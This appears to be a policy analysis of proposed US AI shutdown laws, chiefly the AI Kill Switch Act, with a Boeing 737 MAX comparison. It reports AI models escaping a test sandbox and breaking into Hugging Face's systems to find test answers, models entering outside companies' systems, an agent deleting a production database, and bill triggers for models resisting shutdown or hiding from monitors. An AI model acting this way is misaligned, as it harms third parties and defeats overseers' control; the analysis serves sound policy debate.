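Once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer and the government have little left to decide, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict access to deployed models in extreme cases, but this works only if somebody controls that access. Khan finds a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, whose reporting rules would in effect exempt open models because a developer cannot report dangerous incidents it cannot see.

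The case for checking a model before release is strongest for open-weight models, but so is the worry about regulatory capture. If reviews are expensive or unpredictable, the developers most likely to give up are those that publish their models for free, and companies that sell hosted access would benefit. A fair rule would have to apply the same test of danger to open and hosted models, but judge open models without their safeguards, since users can remove them.

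Even a perfect American rule would not cover every developer. Krikorian notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the June order, and that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. He does not claim that either matched Mythos, but both moved anyone with enough computing power closer to having similar abilities. Neither the Commerce Secretary nor an American developer had a say in those releases.

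Once a model's weights are public, the remaining option is to limit the damage. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would protect government systems but not other people's. OpenAI and Anthropic also both want public spending on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would help wherever a dangerous model came from. The government would hardly ever need to compel a developer to restore an open model, because the Pentagon could use a copy even if the developer regretted publishing the weights.

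## What a law would have to settle: shutdown bills and existing recall powers

Congress has never passed a law setting out when the government may take an AI model offline. In June the Commerce Department used an export statute instead, and Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would bring Fable 5 back. A statute on withdrawal would have to answer seven questions:

1. Which developers and models does it cover?
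2. What kind of event lets officials act?
3. Who decides that the event has happened?
4. What evidence do they need?
5. How much notice does the developer get?
6. Where can the developer appeal, and does the model stay offline in the meantime?
7. What ends the order?

The five senators put most of these questions to the administration in an August letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office published. They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer can fix, and how they would recognise a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked for the criteria for narrowing or lifting a restriction, and for an assurance that developers with comparable models would be treated consistently. The senators did not propose answers, but they wrote that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework", so they want Congress to set the rules. They did not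 say which agency should apply them.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would settle more of the questions. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for the answers to the test, Lieu writes in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026). Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the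 agent turned out to combine an OpenAI GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the models were loose on the internet for four days. It adds that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems after a contractor mistakenly gave them internet access.

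OpenAI went four days without stopping its own models, which is a long time. The company's difficulty seems to have been noticing what the models were doing, and a legal power to order a shutdown would not have helped with that.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The bill would at least make clear which official was answerable for the decision, which was unclear in June.

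The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

The revenue test, read literally, excludes the newest models. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors probably meant to count what a company earns from all its large models. CISA could correct the wording, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, but then the agency that uses the power would also decide its scope. A developer that only publishes weights would fall outside the bill, although a cloud company that earned enough from hosting those weights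 might be covered.

**What lets officials act.** The Secretary must find that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
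- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. The agent's output described the deletion as part of an attempt to fix a problem with login details. That might count as a loss of control, though few people would want a federal shutdown over it. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it could be as mild as suspending one account.

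The trigger is also narrow because the incident must already have happened. A risk is not enough under the text, although Lieu describes the bill as a power over a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". If a spy reported that a hostile government was about to use a model for an attack, the Secretary would have to wait for the attack or act under another law.

**Evidence and notice.** The bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary would not have to warn the developer or show it the evidence, before or after the order. Congress would get a report on the finding, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The developer would have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights and operating data, which is sensible because the model could not be restored without its weights.

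The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request is denied. The developer can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. This is a clearer route to a judge than Anthropic had in June, when export law ruled out most ordinary court review. But the bill does not require the court to expedite the case, and a developer can lose a lot of business in a few weeks.

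A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing either fine. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the entire revenue of a company that just met the bill's $500 million revenue test. Unlike export law, the bill does not provide for prison sentences.

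**What ends the order.** The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order, no review date and no conditions for restoring a model. A developer that fixed the fault in the third week would be too late to ask for reconsideration. It could argue in court that a shutdown is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed. Otherwise it would depend on the Secretary's goodwill, much as Anthropic depended on Lutnick's.

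### Whether the bill would have covered Fable 5

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' press release, presents the bill as a remedy for both the Hugging Face break-in and the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bill's text probably doesn't fit either case.

In the Fable 5 case, the worry was that people would misuse the model. By every public account, the model did what Amazon's researchers asked. It did not resist a shutdown, hide from a monitor or kill anyone. The government's best argument would be that Anthropic never intended Fable 5 to write exploit code, so the model was pursuing an unintended goal. But by that reasoning, every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. The bill's examples are quite different, such as a model that subverts its monitoring or gets hold of its own weights.

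Amazon's work was also a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill's definition includes looking for ways people could misuse the system.

One other provision on misuse would require developers to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that risks breaking the law or the terms of service, including one identified by the Secretary. Suspending the pattern that Amazon had found would have been a far milder response than taking Fable 5 from everybody, and Anthropic's new classifier eventually did more or less suspend it. But the Secretary could use the emergency power to order such a suspension only after a covered incident.

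Lieu complains, fairly, that in June Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that left it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. But his bill would not limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so officials could use the same instrument again the next time they feared that foreigners would misuse a model.

The testing exclusion also complicates the OpenAI case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13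 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may be why the wording fits the case poorly.

A law would need some exclusion for testing. Researchers often try to provoke a model into hiding something, and if every success could bring a federal order, companies would have a reason to stop running these tests. The exclusion could end when a model under test affects someone outside the company.

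### Objections to a shutdown switch

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the shutdown switch a backdoor, a weakness deliberately built into a system that attackers will try to use. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a shutdown switch threatens the availability of a service rather than the privacy of messages. As banks and power grids come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who could turn the agents off could do a lot of damage.

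Under the bill, however, the developer, not the government, would control the shutdown switch and would use it on the Secretary's order. Companies that host models already have a similar ability. In June, Anthropic cut off every user of two models within hours. The bill would therefore add less risk than the word "backdoor" suggests.

A security expert quoted by Computer Weekly warned that criminals might steal the shutdown switch, fake a shutdown order or hold the switch for ransom. The risk of fake orders comes from the bill itself, because today no company expects to receive a shutdown order from CISA. The expert recommended serious authentication and auditing. The bill provides for audits, but only to check that a company has obeyed. It does not require a way to prove that an order is genuine, though Congress could easily add that requirement.

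Others doubt that a switch would work when needed. A powerful system runs on many computers at once, so it cannot be shut off at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The German broadcaster DW notes the concern that models may one day be able to get around a switch. These problems are a reason to build and test shutdown methods early, and companies have started without a law. OpenAI now has staff who must pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

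Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News that models cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Hugging Face case supports his argument for monitoring, but it also makes his claim that models cannot yet grab computers less certain. The bill would require developers to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, but not to monitor for one.

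The CyberScoop article also asks which foreign government would want to run American agents that a US company must be able to switch off. Since June, foreign customers have known that Washington can cut them off even without such a law. A public law with a narrow trigger might worry them less than a private letter, but it would give them little protection because only the developer could appeal.

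The article also objects that CISA would have too much discretion, and that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raise a similar concern about the shutdown proposals in general, writing that who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified "remain dangerously unclear". This bill is clear enough about who can give the order, but the other two questions depend heavily on rules that CISA has yet to write.

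### The other bills

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would leave release decisions with developers and give neither the Commerce Department nor Congress the power to stop a model. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the department within seven days, and in the most serious cases the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress. In June, officials learned of a problem with a model from the head of Amazon, during a phone call about something else. Under the bill, they would hear about such problems from the company that made the model, in a form they could check.

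The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would have Congress itself decide in advance to prohibit a whole class of AI systems. According to a November article in *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the law prohibited a model altogether, its developer could not get it restored by improving its safeguards. Officials would still have to judge whether a particular model had one of the traits, so they would keep considerable power in borderline cases.

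Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build AI systems that humans can shut down. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) covers his dispute with Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican.

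The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set federal rules on risk reporting and audits and, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own. In November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards.

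| Bill | Who could stop a model | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | People, through a built-in shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody new | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by prohibiting a class of systems | Introduced, not passed |
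| FRONTIER Act | Mainly about transparency and audits | Introduced in the House; revised text still to come |

Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses. If he fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and the party will control both chambers from January. Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats took both chambers, though Giella notes that AI is one of the few subjects the parties often agree on.

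### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lieu points out that the government already takes dangerous products off the market, such as contaminated food, hazardous toys and cars with safety defects. These powers come with procedures that his bill lacks. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, must normally give a company the chance to recall a food voluntarily, and must offer a hearing within two days of ordering a recall.

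The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison, because the government stopped a product that people were using every day and later let it return. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but let the planes fly. That December, it estimated that about 15 more could crash over the life of the fleet without a fix. On 11 March 2019, when other countries were already grounding the MAX, the FAA still considered it airworthy.

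The FAA reversed its position two days later in an emergency order. The order cited new evidence from the wreckage in Ethiopia and satellite data on the flight's path, which suggested that the two crashes might have had a common cause. The FAA did not have to prove a common cause. The law (49 U.S.C. 46105) lets it act immediately, with or without notice, in an emergency that affects air safety, but then requires it to begin a proceeding at once. The order was public the same day. Airlines could still get permission to fly empty planes to storage.

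The order itself had no end date, so in that respect it was no better than Lutnick's letter. The difference came afterwards. In August 2020 the FAA published a draft of the changes it would require and gave the public 45 days to comment. On 18 November it lifted the order and issued the final version, with its answers to the comments. Before a MAX could carry passengers again, its airline had to:

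- install new flight-control software that compared two sensors, and new cockpit display software
- reroute some of the wiring
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers
- adopt a revised flight manual.

Pilots also needed new training. Any airline could read the list of conditions and know when it had met them. The FAA withheld many of Boeing's technical documents as confidential, and a passengers' group sued for them and lost. But outsiders could still argue about the conditions before they took effect. In the Fable 5 case, the public learned the terms only after Lutnick and Anthropic had settled them.

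### Where the comparison fails

The FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines could fly it commercially, so the agency already had design standards for judging a repair. No such approval exists for AI models. The FAA's approval did not prevent the crashes, partly because the agency had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. An AI regulator that relied on developers for its tests could miss problems for the same reason.

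The evidence is also different, because investigators had two wrecks and their flight recorders. If officials wait for comparable evidence about an AI model, they may act too late, and if they act earlier, they will often be arguing about harm that has not happened. The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this argument by requiring an incident, which it can do only because it leaves out misuse, where the danger usually has to be predicted.

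Boeing could fix its software because the fault was the same in every plane and would not change in response to the repair. When a developer blocks one jailbreak, as Anthropic did, attackers can respond by looking for others, and the developer cannot show that nobody will find one. A law therefore could not sensibly require a model to be impossible to jailbreak before it is restored. It might instead require that a particular method no longer works and that testers have spent a set time looking for similar ones.

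The FAA also knew where the planes were. Fewer than 400 existed worldwide, and nobody could copy one quickly. An order against an AI model can work similarly if the model is hosted, but not if its weights have been published, because regulators can't track every copy.

The biggest practical difference is that models become outdated much faster than aircraft. The MAX was out of service for 20 months and was still worth flying at the end, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a newer version in about three months. If officials took as long over a model as the FAA took over the MAX, few customers would still want it, so even a decision to restore it would come too late for the developer. A law on withdrawal could require officials to publish the conditions for restoring a model, as the FAA did for the MAX, but it would have to require them within days of the order.
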